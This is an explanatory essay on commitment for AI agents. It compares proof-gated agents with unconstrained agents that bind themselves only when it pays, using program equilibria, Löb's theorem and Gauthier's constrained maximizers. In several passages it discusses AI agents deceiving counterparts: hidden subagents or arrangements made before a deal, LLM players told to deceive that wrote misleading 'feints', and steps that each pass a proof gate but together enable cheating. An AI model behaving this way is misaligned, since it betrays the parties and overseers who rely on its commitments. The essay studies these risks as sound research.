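# Can an unconstrained AI agent gain the benefits of commitment by binding itself only when it pays?

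## Commitment, proof-gated agents and the question at issue

In game theory, a commitment is a restriction on one's own later actions that others can rely on when they choose theirs. It removes options and adds none, so its value comes from how other people act once they know about it. The essay *Precommitments* quotes an example from the economist Thomas Schelling: "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". Nobody wants to be open to lawsuits for its own sake, but a company that couldn't be sued would struggle to borrow money.

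The same reasoning applies to AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions in pursuit of a goal. Some researchers have studied agents that act only when they have a formal proof that the action meets a fixed standard. Such an agent gives up a lot of freedom, but other parties may be able to predict what it will do, and so may offer it deals that they would refuse to a freer, less predictable agent. The main objection is that a free agent could bind itself for one deal at a time and stay free for everything else.

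### What a believed promise is worth

Suppose two traders each hold a parcel worth 1 point to its owner and 2 points to the other trader. If both send their parcels, each ends with 2 points. If neither does, each ends with 1. If only one sends, the sender ends with 0 and the other with 3. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses these payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of failed cooperation. Sending the parcel counts as cooperating, and keeping it counts as defecting. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff.

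| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The traders meet once, and each chooses without seeing the other's choice. A trader who keeps the parcel gets 3 points instead of 2 if the other trader sends, and 1 instead of 0 if the other trader keeps. So both keep their parcels and end with 1 point each, although both would prefer 2. This holds as long as the points in the table reflect everything the traders care about, including any harm to their reputations.

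Now suppose one trader, the agent, makes a conditional promise: "I will send my parcel if you send yours, and otherwise I will keep it." The other trader is the counterpart, the party who must find the commitment credible. A counterpart who believes the promise expects 2 points for sending and 1 for keeping, and so sends. Both traders end with 2 points instead of the 1 they would have had without the promise. The counterpart does not have to promise anything, because the agent's promise already makes sending the better choice.

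The promise has to be conditional. If the agent promised to send no matter what, the counterpart could keep its own parcel and collect 3. The counterpart also has to believe the promise, but once its parcel has arrived, the agent gets 3 by breaking its word and 2 by keeping it. A counterpart who has only the agent's word will foresee this and keep the parcel, so both will again get only 1. The agent would therefore give up some of its payoff to make its promise believable, but never more than the one point it gains from the deal.

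### How a proof gate works

A proof gate is a component that lets an action through only with a checked proof that the action meets a fixed criterion. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, described one in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Their agent has a fallback policy, which names a safe default action for every situation, and a "suggester", an intelligent program that nobody has to trust. When the agent observes some situation *o*, the suggester looks for an action *a* that improves on the default. It must hand over *a* together with a formal proof, in some fixed set of axioms, of the inequality

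EU(*o*, *a*) ≥ EU(*o*, fallback(*o*)),

where EU is expected utility, the average value of the results weighted by their probability. A small checker then goes through the proof line by line. If every line is valid, the agent takes action *a*. If the proof has a mistake in it, or if the suggester comes back with nothing, the agent takes the default action.

Checking a proof is mechanical even when finding it is hard, so the suggester can be arbitrarily clever and opaque and the agent will still do at least as well as its fallback policy. This guarantee requires that the axioms prove only true statements and that the formula for EU describe the world correctly, since the proof is about the formula. Fallenstein and Soares suggest "do nothing" as a first fallback because they consider it unlikely to destroy the world.

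Here, a proof-gated agent is one whose every action since it was built has passed through such a gate. An unconstrained agent is a capable optimizer whose actions need no proof.

A gate with this criterion would not reassure the trader with the parcel. Once the agent has the counterpart's parcel, it can easily prove that keeping its own is better by its standards, and the gate would allow the betrayal. To support a promise, the criterion has to mention the promise, for instance by requiring that the action break no agreement in force. The fallback also has to be chosen carefully, because "do nothing" in the parcel game means keeping the parcel, so an agent that fails to find its proof in time defects by default. A gate is well suited to showing that an agent will never do some forbidden thing. Showing that it will do what it promised is harder, because either the promised act must be the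 fallback or the counterpart needs good reason to believe that the suggester will find the proof.

### Where the design comes from and what it costs

This design came out of asking how an agent that can rewrite its own code could trust the next version of itself, not out of work on trade. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the problem as a chain of agents, each of which builds its successor only after proving that doing so serves a fixed goal. If every proof is sound, the last agent still serves the first agent's goal.

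A parent agent has difficulty proving that it can trust a successor. The successor will act on whatever its axioms prove, so the parent must prove that everything those axioms prove is true. If both agents use the same axioms, the parent must therefore prove that these axioms never prove the false statement 0 = 1, which means proving that they are consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent set of axioms of the relevant strength can prove its own consistency, so the parent cannot approve even an exact copy of itself by this argument. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle, after a related theorem by the logician Martin Löb.

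One workaround is to give each successor weaker axioms than its parent, but then the agent can rewrite itself only a limited number of times. In Fallenstein and Soares's example, an agent that starts seven levels up can rewrite itself seven times. Assuming that successors reason correctly is worse. An agent whose goal is to get a button pressed can then put off pressing it forever, reasoning each time that its later self will either press the button or have a proof that it will be pressed.

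Fallenstein and Soares describe a partial repair, an endless sequence of axiom systems in which each can prove the next sound for a limited class of statements, including "up to time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world". A more recent post, *Working through a small tiling result*, describes another, using a toy program that must accept chocolate and accept only successors that will do the same. The program can approve a copy of itself if it only has to prove that each later successor will come with its own proof, but not if it has to prove outright that all later successors are good. Even with the weaker requirement, it rejects some harmless candidates, such as a program that looks for a proof that a proof exists.

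Self-improvement is only the most studied case of a wider limitation. A proof-gated agent must forgo any good action that has no proof, or none the agent can find in the time it has. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, observes that only some safe policies are provably safe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) describes a tradeoff based on proof size, in which checking stays fast but the agent loses every legitimate action whose proof is more complex than the checker allows.

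Better theorem-proving software reduces this burden but doesn't remove it, because much of the difficulty lies in stating the facts formally. Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical environment, but think it is a natural one for reasoning about source code. A proof gate will therefore be most burdensome when an agent deals with weather, markets and people, and least burdensome when the agent has to prove how a short program behaves. This matters for the objection because it suggests requiring proofs only about the short program.

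### The claimed advantage and the reply

The case for trading with a proof-gated agent is that others can prove what it will do, at least in the respects its criterion covers. A counterpart needs only to read the checker and the criterion and confirm that no action bypasses them. It does not need to understand the suggester, which may be enormous and inscrutable. Game theorists have shown that this kind of transparency can change the outcome of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) constructs programs that cooperate only if they can prove that the other side will. An opaque agent cannot offer such evidence, even if its intentions are good.

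The reply is that an opaque agent can still make binding promises, as people do. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out that people have only partial access to one another's intentions and use contracts, treaties and audits to make their commitments credible. An unconstrained agent has further options. It can send a representative, a simple and verifiable program that acts for it in one negotiation. It can escrow code, placing a program where the agent can no longer change it and others can check that it runs. Or it can accept a contract under which its tools work only if given a proof, as *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes in detail. All of these are forms of selective self-binding, in which the agent makes some of its future behaviour verifiable and fixed, but only where it expects to gain.

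For example, suppose an agent faces 100 decisions, ten of which are parcel exchanges with strangers. A proof-gated agent that every stranger believes earns a total of 10 points more on those exchanges than an agent that no stranger believes. But if the gate also blocks the best action in 30 of the other 90 decisions, and the agent loses half a point each time, it loses 15 points and finishes 5 points behind the agent that no stranger believes. An unconstrained agent that binds itself only for the ten exchanges gives up some points to make those bindings, but it gains the same 10 points and loses nothing on the other 90 decisions.

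If bindings are easy to make and strangers believe them, the unconstrained agent does better than the proof-gated agent whatever the other numbers are, because it can copy that agent only when doing so benefits it. The argument therefore depends on whether a binding made on demand is as good as one built in from the start.

### What any binding must supply

The counterpart can rely on a binding only if the counterpart can check it, the agent cannot undo it, it covers everything relevant to the deal, and it comes early enough. Ordinary promises meet none of these conditions.

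Suppose a plumber promises copper pipe, fits plastic, and plasters over the wall before the owner gets home. A careful owner who can't check the pipe won't pay extra for copper, even to an honest plumber, so the honest plumber loses business too. Even a real restriction fails if the people it is meant to influence don't know about it. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a survey of ways in which AI systems might bind themselves, mentions the automatic nuclear retaliation system that the Soviet Union is thought to have built and told outsiders almost nothing about. Such a system can deter only those who know it exists. Similarly, an AI agent's counterpart has to know that the program it has read is the program that is running.

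An agent that can patch the code it has shown, or whose owner can switch it off halfway through the deal, has not bound itself. It is like a shop that tells customers its winter coats will never be cheaper than they are today, then halves the price a week later. The customers could check the price on the label, but the shop could still print new labels. Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens and sail on, did bind himself. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them not to release him until the ship had passed the island.

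Coverage concerns what the promise leaves out. Suppose a hairdresser sells her salon, promises the buyer not to open another one in town, and then visits her old customers in their homes. She has kept to the wording of her promise, but the buyer has still lost the customers he paid for. An agent could similarly send an honest representative to the parcel exchange and have some other part of itself steal the parcel back. The survey argues more generally that however solid a simple automatic device is, the intelligent agent behind it may have arranged the surroundings so that it can still defect.

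The last failure is binding too late. A woman agrees by telephone to sell her car and plans to sign the papers when the buyer arrives. He drives for three hours, but before he gets there she sells it to a neighbour who offered more. Signing would have held her to the sale, but the buyer had to make the trip, relying on her to sell, before she signed. A binding can also come too late to cover what the agent has already done. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that an agent might secretly change something in its environment and then rebuild itself to be fully transparent, and a search of its code would not easily reveal the change.

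A proof-gated agent can easily answer questions about timing, because its gate was in place before any counterpart came along. It can answer questions about coverage fairly well, because every action has had to pass through the gate. These answers matter only to a counterpart who can confirm the agent's history, and a history may be harder to check than a program. The unconstrained agent has to supply all four things afresh for each deal, using resources worth less than the deal.

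## The case for binding only when it pays

An unconstrained agent can take every action that a proof-gated agent can, and many others. It can also install a proof gate in itself. It should therefore do at least as well as the proof-gated agent.

Extra options can hurt an agent in a game, so the argument is wrong in this simple form. The trader in the parcel exchange loses a point because it can keep its parcel and the other trader knows it. The argument works only if giving up options also counts as an option. Let V(*P*) be the payoff an agent can expect if it submits the program *P* to act for it. If counterparts look only at *P* and not at who submitted it, V(*P*) is the same for the gated agent and the unconstrained agent. The unconstrained agent can choose any program, while the gated agent can choose only those its gate allows, so the unconstrained agent's best choice is at least as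 good.

For this to hold, the program must also determine what happens, not just recommend it. Although the unconstrained agent can install a gate today, it can't arrange to have always had one. This limitation matters only to counterparts who care what the agent did before the deal.

### Sending a representative

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about decision theory, has defended this argument for AI systems that are too complicated or too secretive to show anyone their code. To the objection that an AI which shares its source code exposes its weaknesses to rivals, and so has a reason to send them false code, Nesov replies that the AI doesn't have to share its own code. Each party can write a negotiator, a separate program that can reason about other negotiators, and submit it to an arena that runs them together and announces only the verdict. The party behind the negotiator, its principal, can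 stay inscrutable, and could even be a human. Each principal also has a reason to submit a negotiator that is easy to understand, because the other negotiators have to work out what it will do.

Simple representatives of this kind already exist. A bidder on eBay can set a maximum price and let a small program bid for them. The other bidders need to know how the program bids, but nothing about the bidder's character.

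The main difficulty, as Nesov himself says, is that everyone has to expect the principals to respect the verdict, whatever it is. A principal could send a sincere negotiator and then ignore the result. In the parcel exchange, a representative would have to control the parcel, because if the agent still holds it, the representative's decision to send it is only advice.

### Programs that read each other

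Game theorists have studied a setting in which this difficulty doesn't arise. In a program game, each player submits a program, a computer gives each program the text of the other, and the programs' outputs become the players' moves. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player can gain by changing only their own program. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) built the idea on an observation he credits to the mathematician John von Neumann, that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

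Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma compares its own text with the other program's. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. If both traders submit this program, both parcels are sent and each trader gets 2 points. If one trader submits anything else, the other trader's program keeps its parcel, and the trader who switched gets at most 1 point. Neither trader can therefore gain by switching, even though they meet only once and have no reputations to protect.

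The program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Critch points out that both sides defect if one copy has an added comment, or if one is written in Python and the other in C++. Two strangers who each submit a program meant to cooperate would therefore fail to cooperate unless they had agreed on the exact text beforehand.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study a less brittle kind of program, which bases its choice on running the other program. It treats two opponents the same if they behave the same. In the obvious version, however, each program begins by running the other, so neither ever finishes.

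A program can also use proofs to decide whether to cooperate. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) analyse a program whose rule is "defect unless proof of cooperation", which later authors call DupocBot. It reads the other program and searches all proofs of up to *L* characters for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. DupocBot is a version of the proof-seeking programs of Barasz and colleagues that could, in principle, run on a real computer.

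When the limit *L* is 10, no useful proof fits, so DupocBot defects even against a program that always cooperates. When *L* is a billion, about 200,000 pages of text, a proof about such a simple program fits easily.

No opponent can exploit DupocBot, whatever the limit. It cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent cooperates. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, any opponent it cooperates with also cooperates, so its worst possible outcome is mutual defection.

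### Why two DupocBots cooperate

When two copies of DupocBot meet, each finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate, if *L* is large enough. This happens even though each needs the proof before it will cooperate and neither contains an instruction to go first. When Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% expected both searches to run out and both programs to defect.

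The explanation is Löb's theorem, which also gives the Löbian obstacle its name. □X means "X has a proof". By Löb's theorem, if a proof system can prove "□X implies X", then it can prove X. Let M be the statement that both programs cooperate. If we ignore the length limit for now, the argument runs as follows.

1. Reading the code shows that □M implies M. If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, each program will find it, learn that the other cooperates, and cooperate.
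2. Logicians know how to construct sentences that refer to themselves. Let Ψ be the sentence "if this sentence has a proof, then both programs cooperate". In symbols, Ψ is equivalent to "□Ψ implies M".
3. Suppose that Ψ has a proof. Then "□Ψ implies M" has a proof as well, because it is equivalent to Ψ. There is also a proof of □Ψ, since one can write out the steps of checking the proof of Ψ. Together these give a proof of M. So □Ψ implies □M.
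4. Step 3 says that □Ψ implies □M, and step 1 says that □M implies M. So □Ψ implies M. But this is exactly what Ψ says, so the argument has just proved Ψ.
5. Since Ψ now has a proof, □Ψ is true. By step 4, M is true, and both programs cooperate.

These five steps are a proof of M, the kind of proof each program searches for. The reasoning doesn't have to go on forever, because the self-reference is contained in one finite sentence.

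Critch's bounded version of the theorem shows that the proof grows much more slowly than the length limit *L*, so it fits once *L* passes some threshold. That result assumes that a proof system can verify its own proofs with little overhead. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) specifies a particular system, proves that its verification overhead is low enough, and checks the whole argument in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. The proof establishes that a threshold exists but doesn't give its size.

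The argument also works when the two programs aren't identical. Step 1 requires only that each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. Barasz and colleagues show that programs of this kind can cooperate even if they use different programming languages or different axioms, as long as the axioms have enough in common. Two strangers could therefore write their representatives separately.

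CupodBot does worse than DupocBot, even though its rule looks friendlier. It cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. When two CupodBots meet, the same five steps apply with "defect" in place of "cooperate", so both defect. Critch and colleagues conclude that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first adopt rules more like DupocBot's.

They also conjectured that DupocBot would exploit CupodBot, but could not prove it. Duclaux and colleagues proved it for their system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, and swapping them throughout DupocBot gives CupodBot. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves against each other. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while CupodBot cooperates.

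### Why a representative is enough in a program game

DupocBot cooperates only with programs whose cooperation it can prove, so it defects against a cooperative program whose code is too tangled to analyse. An unconstrained agent made of billions of uninterpretable numbers would therefore fare badly if it submitted itself. But it can submit DupocBot, which is a few lines long, and score the same 2 points against another DupocBot that a proof-gated agent would. If it submitted a program that defects, it would get at most 1 against that opponent. The agent doesn't need to be trustworthy in general, because the rules of the game make the submitted program's output the agent's move.

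How well this works depends on what the other side submits. Duclaux and colleagues worked out the outcome of every pairing among eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and programs that always cooperate or always defect. When players could choose their programs at random, both submitted DupocBot at least one time in nine in every equilibrium with full cooperation. No other program appeared in all of those equilibria. The researchers also simulated populations in which higher-scoring programs become more common. The outcomes of two pairings depend on an unsolved problem about the lengths of proofs. Every population ended up cooperating fully when the researchers assumed one answer to that problem, and 95.9% did when they assumed the opposite.

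But mutual defection is also an equilibrium. If the other trader's program always keeps its parcel, no representative can do better than to keep its own.

Some cooperative programs may also fail to get cooperation from DupocBot. One program in the same work cooperates with everyone except CupodBot. To show that this program will cooperate, DupocBot must prove that the program's own search for a proof will fail, and nobody knows whether such a proof fits within the limit. So a good representative must cooperate for reasons that others can easily prove.

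Searching for proofs is another practical obstacle, because going through all possible proofs in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues observe that the theorem holds whatever the search order. If each program tries the right proof first, both finish in a fraction of a second. A principal could therefore find the proof in advance and build it into the representative, so that the counterpart only has to check it.

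### How much conditional commitments can achieve

Mutual cooperation is one of many outcomes that conditional commitments can support. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) considers two players who can each choose a commitment device, a rule that picks the player's move based on the other player's device. It proves that a single set of simple devices can support every pair of payoffs that is feasible and individually rational. A pair is feasible if some combination of moves, possibly random, produces it. It is individually rational if each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself whatever the other does.

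In the parcel exchange, either trader can guarantee itself 1 point by keeping its parcel. So the theorem covers the outcome where both traders get 2, but it also covers unequal ones. Suppose the counterpart always sends its parcel and the agent sends its own half the time. The agent gets 2 or 3 points with equal chance, averaging 2.5, and the counterpart gets 2 or 0, averaging 1. Suitable devices can make this an equilibrium too, because a counterpart that rejects this arrangement can expect only 1.

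In some games the players have to randomise together, for example when they would like to take turns getting the better deal but will meet only once. Kalai and colleagues use jointly controlled lotteries for this. In the simplest kind, each player secretly picks heads or tails, and the result depends on whether the picks match. A player who picks at random makes the result fair, whatever the other player does.

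The theorem helps the case for selective self-binding because the commitments in it are voluntary. Each player can still play the original game without committing. So a player doesn't have to be a committed kind of agent to reach any of these outcomes, and only has to choose a device when the game begins. The theorem leaves open which outcome the players will reach, and it assumes that each device determines its owner's move.

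### What it is worth to stay free

Outside a program game, binding takes resources, and counterparts may not believe the agent is bound. A simple calculation with invented figures illustrates the trade-off.

Suppose that a share *q* of an agent's encounters offers a deal, and that each deal is worth *G* to the agent if the counterpart believes its commitment. Counterparts believe the proof-gated agent with probability b_g and the selective agent, the one that binds itself on demand, with probability b_s. The gate costs *c* in every encounter, since it sometimes blocks the best action. Binding on demand costs *k*, which the selective agent pays only when there is a deal, but which it loses if the counterpart doesn't believe it. Compared with an agent that never binds itself, the average gains per encounter are

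proof-gated agent: q × b_g × G − c

selective agent: q × (b_s × G − k).

Suppose one encounter in ten offers a deal worth 10 points. The gate takes half a point from the agent's payoff in every encounter, while binding on demand takes 1 point each time the agent binds. If counterparts believe both agents with probability 0.9, the gated agent gains 0.1 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 = 0.4 points per encounter, and the selective agent gains 0.1 × (0.9 × 10 − 1) = 0.8 points. If the probability that counterparts believe the selective agent, b_s, drops to 0.4, its gain falls to 0.3 points and the gated agent does better. The two agents gain the same amount when b_s is 0.5.

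Binding may also come too late for some deals, as it did for the woman selling her car. If the agent loses a share *t* of its gains in this way, its average gain becomes q × ((1 − t) × b_s × G − k). With both beliefs at 0.9, the selective agent stays ahead until *t* reaches about 44%.

| Change from the starting figures | Proof-gated agent | Selective agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Counterparts believe the selective agent with probability 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
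| The selective agent loses half its gains by binding late | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| One encounter in 25 offers a deal | −0.14 | 0.32 |
| Every encounter offers a deal | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| Every encounter offers a deal, but worth only 1 point | 0.4 | 0 |

The selective agent does better only if deals are fairly rare. When counterparts believe both agents equally and no binding comes too late, it does better as long as *q* is smaller than *c*/*k*, which is one half with these figures. An agent that spends most of its time making deals with strangers would do better to set up a gate once than to make a new binding for each deal.

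The gated agent also does better on small deals. In the last row, the selective agent would have to give up 1 point to gain 0.9 on average, so it turns every deal down. The gated agent collects these gains because its commitment is already in place. A selective agent could narrow the gap by reusing the same representative, which would spread the 1 point needed to build it across many deals.

The selective agent has one advantage that doesn't depend on the exact figures. If deals turn out to be scarce or counterparts suspicious, it can stop binding itself and lose nothing further, while the gated agent keeps incurring *c*. This assumes the selective agent can tell which deals are worth binding itself for.

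### Language models in program games

Language models have no proof gate, so their performance in program games shows whether an unconstrained agent can write a readable representative and understand someone else's. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) first tested understanding by asking models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all of ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when comments and informative class names were removed, and 84% of the time when nearly every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string. The models were following the programs' logic, although they had more difficulty with programs that make random choices. Newer models are much stronger, so these scores are weak evidence of what models can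 do now.

The researchers then had copies of Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, a model wrote a plan in English and turned it into a Python program, which then played ten rounds. Before writing its next program, the model could read the code its opponent had just used. One kind of player tried only to maximise its own payoff, a second tried to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third was instructed to deceive where this would help. The researchers ran every pairing ten times, both in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in a game where players collect coloured coins on a grid and can take coins that belong to the other player.

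The deceptive players did not score much higher than their opponents, although they wrote more programs designed to exploit them. They were also the only players to write a significant number of feints, programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead a reader. The cooperative players lost some points to the other two kinds, but not many.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used these scores to simulate populations in which the more successful kinds of player spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative players was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the coin game, the players who maximised their payoff took over the whole population. So being able to read an opponent's code did not reliably lead to honest play.

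These results support selective self-binding less than they might seem to. The programs played ten rounds, so they could sustain cooperation through reward and punishment, without commitment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models soon settled on simple programs that mostly copied the opponent's last move. Their programs examined the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less after that. The experiment also involved no formal proofs. A feint might fool a model that judges code by reading it, but DupocBot would not cooperate without a proof.

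Human programmers had similar trouble. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing code was so unreliable in a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament that the top finishers ignored their opponents' programs. The organisers of a later tournament gave entrants a safe way to run the opposing program instead. In the paper's own game, players write their strategies in ordinary prose instead of code, and a language model interprets them. This makes a representative easier to write, but a proof checker can't check it.

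In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model repeatedly rewrite its program in response to the other player's code, using the resulting scores and automatic tests as feedback. This worked in several simple coordination games and in a task where players gather food together. Players in such games mostly want the same thing, so the results show that models can adapt to code they have read, but not that they can make a believable promise when they would gain by breaking it.

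There is better evidence that an unconstrained model can produce proofs that others can check without trusting it. In about two months, agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean behind the results of Duclaux and colleagues. The researchers chose the definitions and statements, and Lean checked every proof, so the models didn't have to be trustworthy. If such proofs became easier to produce, the cost of binding on demand, *k*, would fall. The cost of a gate, *c*, would also fall, because a gated agent could prove more of its good actions acceptable.

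An agent that can bind itself also needs the skill to choose the right deals. An earlier project by the blockchain research group Flashbots, *FRP-38*, gave Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the ability to make binding contracts. Cooperation rose markedly in simple games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, but results were mixed in more complicated ones. In a game about harvesting apples, GPT-4 agents several times proposed or accepted contracts that penalized them for picking nearby apples, even when they were surrounded by apples. They then picked the apples anyway and incurred the penalty. The other models turned down contracts more often and rarely made this mistake.

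## The case for being provable from the start

An agent that binds itself deal by deal has to notice each deal, judge it correctly and act before the counterpart gives up. A proof-gated agent doesn't have to do any of this. The case for gating agents from the start is that the gate covers encounters nobody foresaw, that the agent has had no ungated period in which to make hidden arrangements, and that it doesn't choose when to bind itself, so the timing reveals nothing about it.

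### Deals the agent never hears about

A farmer is deciding whether to leave crates of plums at the end of her lane for a robot van to collect or drive them to market herself. If she suspects that the van might steal them, she drives them herself and never contacts the van's operator. The agent that runs the van would have bound itself to get the job, but it never learns about the job. If a gate has always stopped the van from taking goods it has no right to, and the farmer knows this, she leaves the crates out.

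In the earlier calculation, the proof-gated agent gained 0.4 points per encounter and the selective agent gained 0.8, on the assumption that the selective agent notices every deal. If it notices only a share *n* of them, its gain is 0.8 × *n*, since it neither gains nor loses points on the deals it misses. It falls behind the proof-gated agent if it misses more than half its deals. It may also have trouble estimating how many it misses, because people like the farmer leave no record of having considered it.

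The unconstrained agent could publish a standing commitment never to take other people's goods. This would reach the farmer but, as a gate would, restrict the agent in every encounter where goods are lying around. Each further commitment removes more of the freedom that made selective self-binding attractive.

A gate, however, covers only what its criterion mentions. A gate that blocks theft gives the farmer no assurance that the van won't report her prices to a rival. Covering encounters nobody foresaw requires a broad criterion, such as "harm nobody who relies on you", but broad criteria are the hardest to state in formal logic. A narrow criterion, such as "open no crate without its owner's code", makes proofs easier but covers few unforeseen encounters.

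### Arrangements made before the deal

A locksmith sells his house. He gives the buyer every key he has and signs a promise never to go inside again, which he intends to keep. But a month earlier, he gave his brother a copy of the front door key. Nothing the locksmith signs can undo that, and the buyer won't discover it by searching him on the day of the sale.

An unconstrained agent can do the same before it writes an honest representative. It may have paid an accomplice or left a program running on someone else's server. One participant in an online discussion of agents that make part of their code readable worried that the other side might already have created hidden subagents to look for bugs in the readable part.

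If a proof-gated agent's criterion has forbidden such preparations since the agent was built, the gate would have blocked them. The counterpart then only has to confirm that nothing ever bypassed the gate. That may be hard, but it is a more definite task than searching the world for copied keys.

Even a complete history of gated actions could not rule out preparations for cheating if the gate's criterion were too weak. The suggester, the untrusted program that proposes actions, could put forward a series of steps that each pass the gate but together make cheating easier later, such as storing a backup abroad and then renting a server near it. To prevent this, the criterion would have to cover the steps' combined effect.

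### What declining to bind gives away

An agent that binds itself for some deals and not for others shows people which deals to scrutinize. If a builder lets a client inspect every floor of a new house except the cellar, the client will want to see the cellar.

Imagine 100 agents, 10 of which plan to cheat in a certain kind of deal. The cheats decline to bind themselves 90% of the time. The honest agents decline 20% of the time, because binding would take more resources than the deal is worth to them. So 9 cheats and 18 honest agents decline. A counterpart who sees an agent decline should raise its estimate that the agent will cheat from one in ten to one in three. A proof-gated agent doesn't choose whether to bind itself in each deal, so its counterparts can't draw this kind of inference.

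In a parcel exchange between strangers, this leak does no extra harm, because the counterpart would keep its parcel anyway unless the agent bound itself. The leak matters more when the counterpart, such as an old customer, would otherwise have trusted the agent.

An unconstrained agent could avoid the leak by binding itself whenever anyone asked, but it would then lose part of its saving by binding itself even for deals too small to justify it. If binding took fewer resources, that loss would shrink, but each refusal would look more suspicious. If honest agents declined only 2% of the time, a refusal would raise the estimated probability that an agent will cheat to 83%. An agent that wants to keep people's trust may therefore end up binding itself in nearly every deal.

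### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

Philosophers have long argued about whether people should bind themselves in this way. In *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes describes a Fool who thinks it sensible to make agreements and to break them whenever that pays. David Gauthier answered the Fool in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) by comparing two kinds of people. A straightforward maximizer does whatever will bring the most benefit, given what others are likely to do. A constrained maximizer keeps agreements with people who seem likely to keep theirs, even when breaking an agreement would bring more benefit. Gauthier argued that it is rational to become a constrained maximizer, because people shut known cheats out of their agreements.

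This argument requires people to be able to tell the two kinds apart. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions fairly well but not with certainty. Whether constraint pays then depends on three numbers:

- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate.
- *e* is the chance that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward one for a cooperator and gets exploited.
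- *r* is the share of constrained maximizers in the population.

In the parcel exchange, a constrained maximizer who meets another gets 2 points if they recognise each other and 1 if they don't, for an average of 1 + *p*. Against a straightforward maximizer, a constrained one gets 0 with probability *e* and otherwise 1, for an average of 1 − *e*. A straightforward maximizer who meets a constrained one gets 3 with probability *e* and otherwise 1, for an average of 1 + 2*e*. Two straightforward maximizers get 1 each. The averages over the whole population are

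constrained: 1 + *r* × *p* − (1 − *r*) × *e*

straightforward: 1 + 2 × *r* × *e*.

The constrained maximizer does better when *p*/*e* is greater than 1 + 1/*r*. Suppose *p* is 0.8 and *e* is 0.2, so *p*/*e* is 4.

| Share of constrained maximizers | *p*/*e* must exceed | Constrained maximizer's average | Straightforward maximizer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 1.70 | 1.36 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
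| 25% | 5 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 11 | 0.90 | 1.04 |

With these chances of recognition and exploitation, constraint pays only if more than a third of the population is already constrained. The threshold also rises with the temptation to cheat. In a population split evenly between the two kinds, *p*/*e* must exceed 3 if keeping one's own parcel after receiving another is worth 3 points, and 5 if it is worth 5.

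A gate that counterparts can read would raise *p* and lower *e*. If *e* fell to zero, constraint would pay in any population with at least a few constrained members whom the agent could recognise. DupocBot, a program that defects unless it can prove that the other side will cooperate, has an *e* of zero. But an unconstrained agent can submit DupocBot as its representative, so Gauthier's condition supports readable conditional cooperation, not a gate on everything the agent does.

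The condition also takes the rest of the population as given. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that Gauthier's argument applies only to one actor joining a population of people who simply follow rules. If two rational actors each choose whether to constrain themselves, both will do so only under very demanding assumptions. Programs already in use simply follow rules, so the argument applies better to an agent that joins them than to people. It applies less well to the programs' owners, who can replace their programs.

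Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, use a related idea to explain why people cooperate in experiments even when defecting would earn them more money. A translucent player believes that if it switches to defection, the other player may notice and respond. Suppose the counterpart plans to send its parcel, but if the agent decides to keep its own, the counterpart has a chance *a* of noticing and keeping its parcel too. The agent expects 3 − 2*a* points for keeping and 2 for sending, so sending is better when *a* exceeds one half. Critch and colleagues point out that results of this kind assume everyone knows that everyone else is rational, which may be unrealistic for present-day systems and institutions.

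### Seeming constrained, and being constrained for a while

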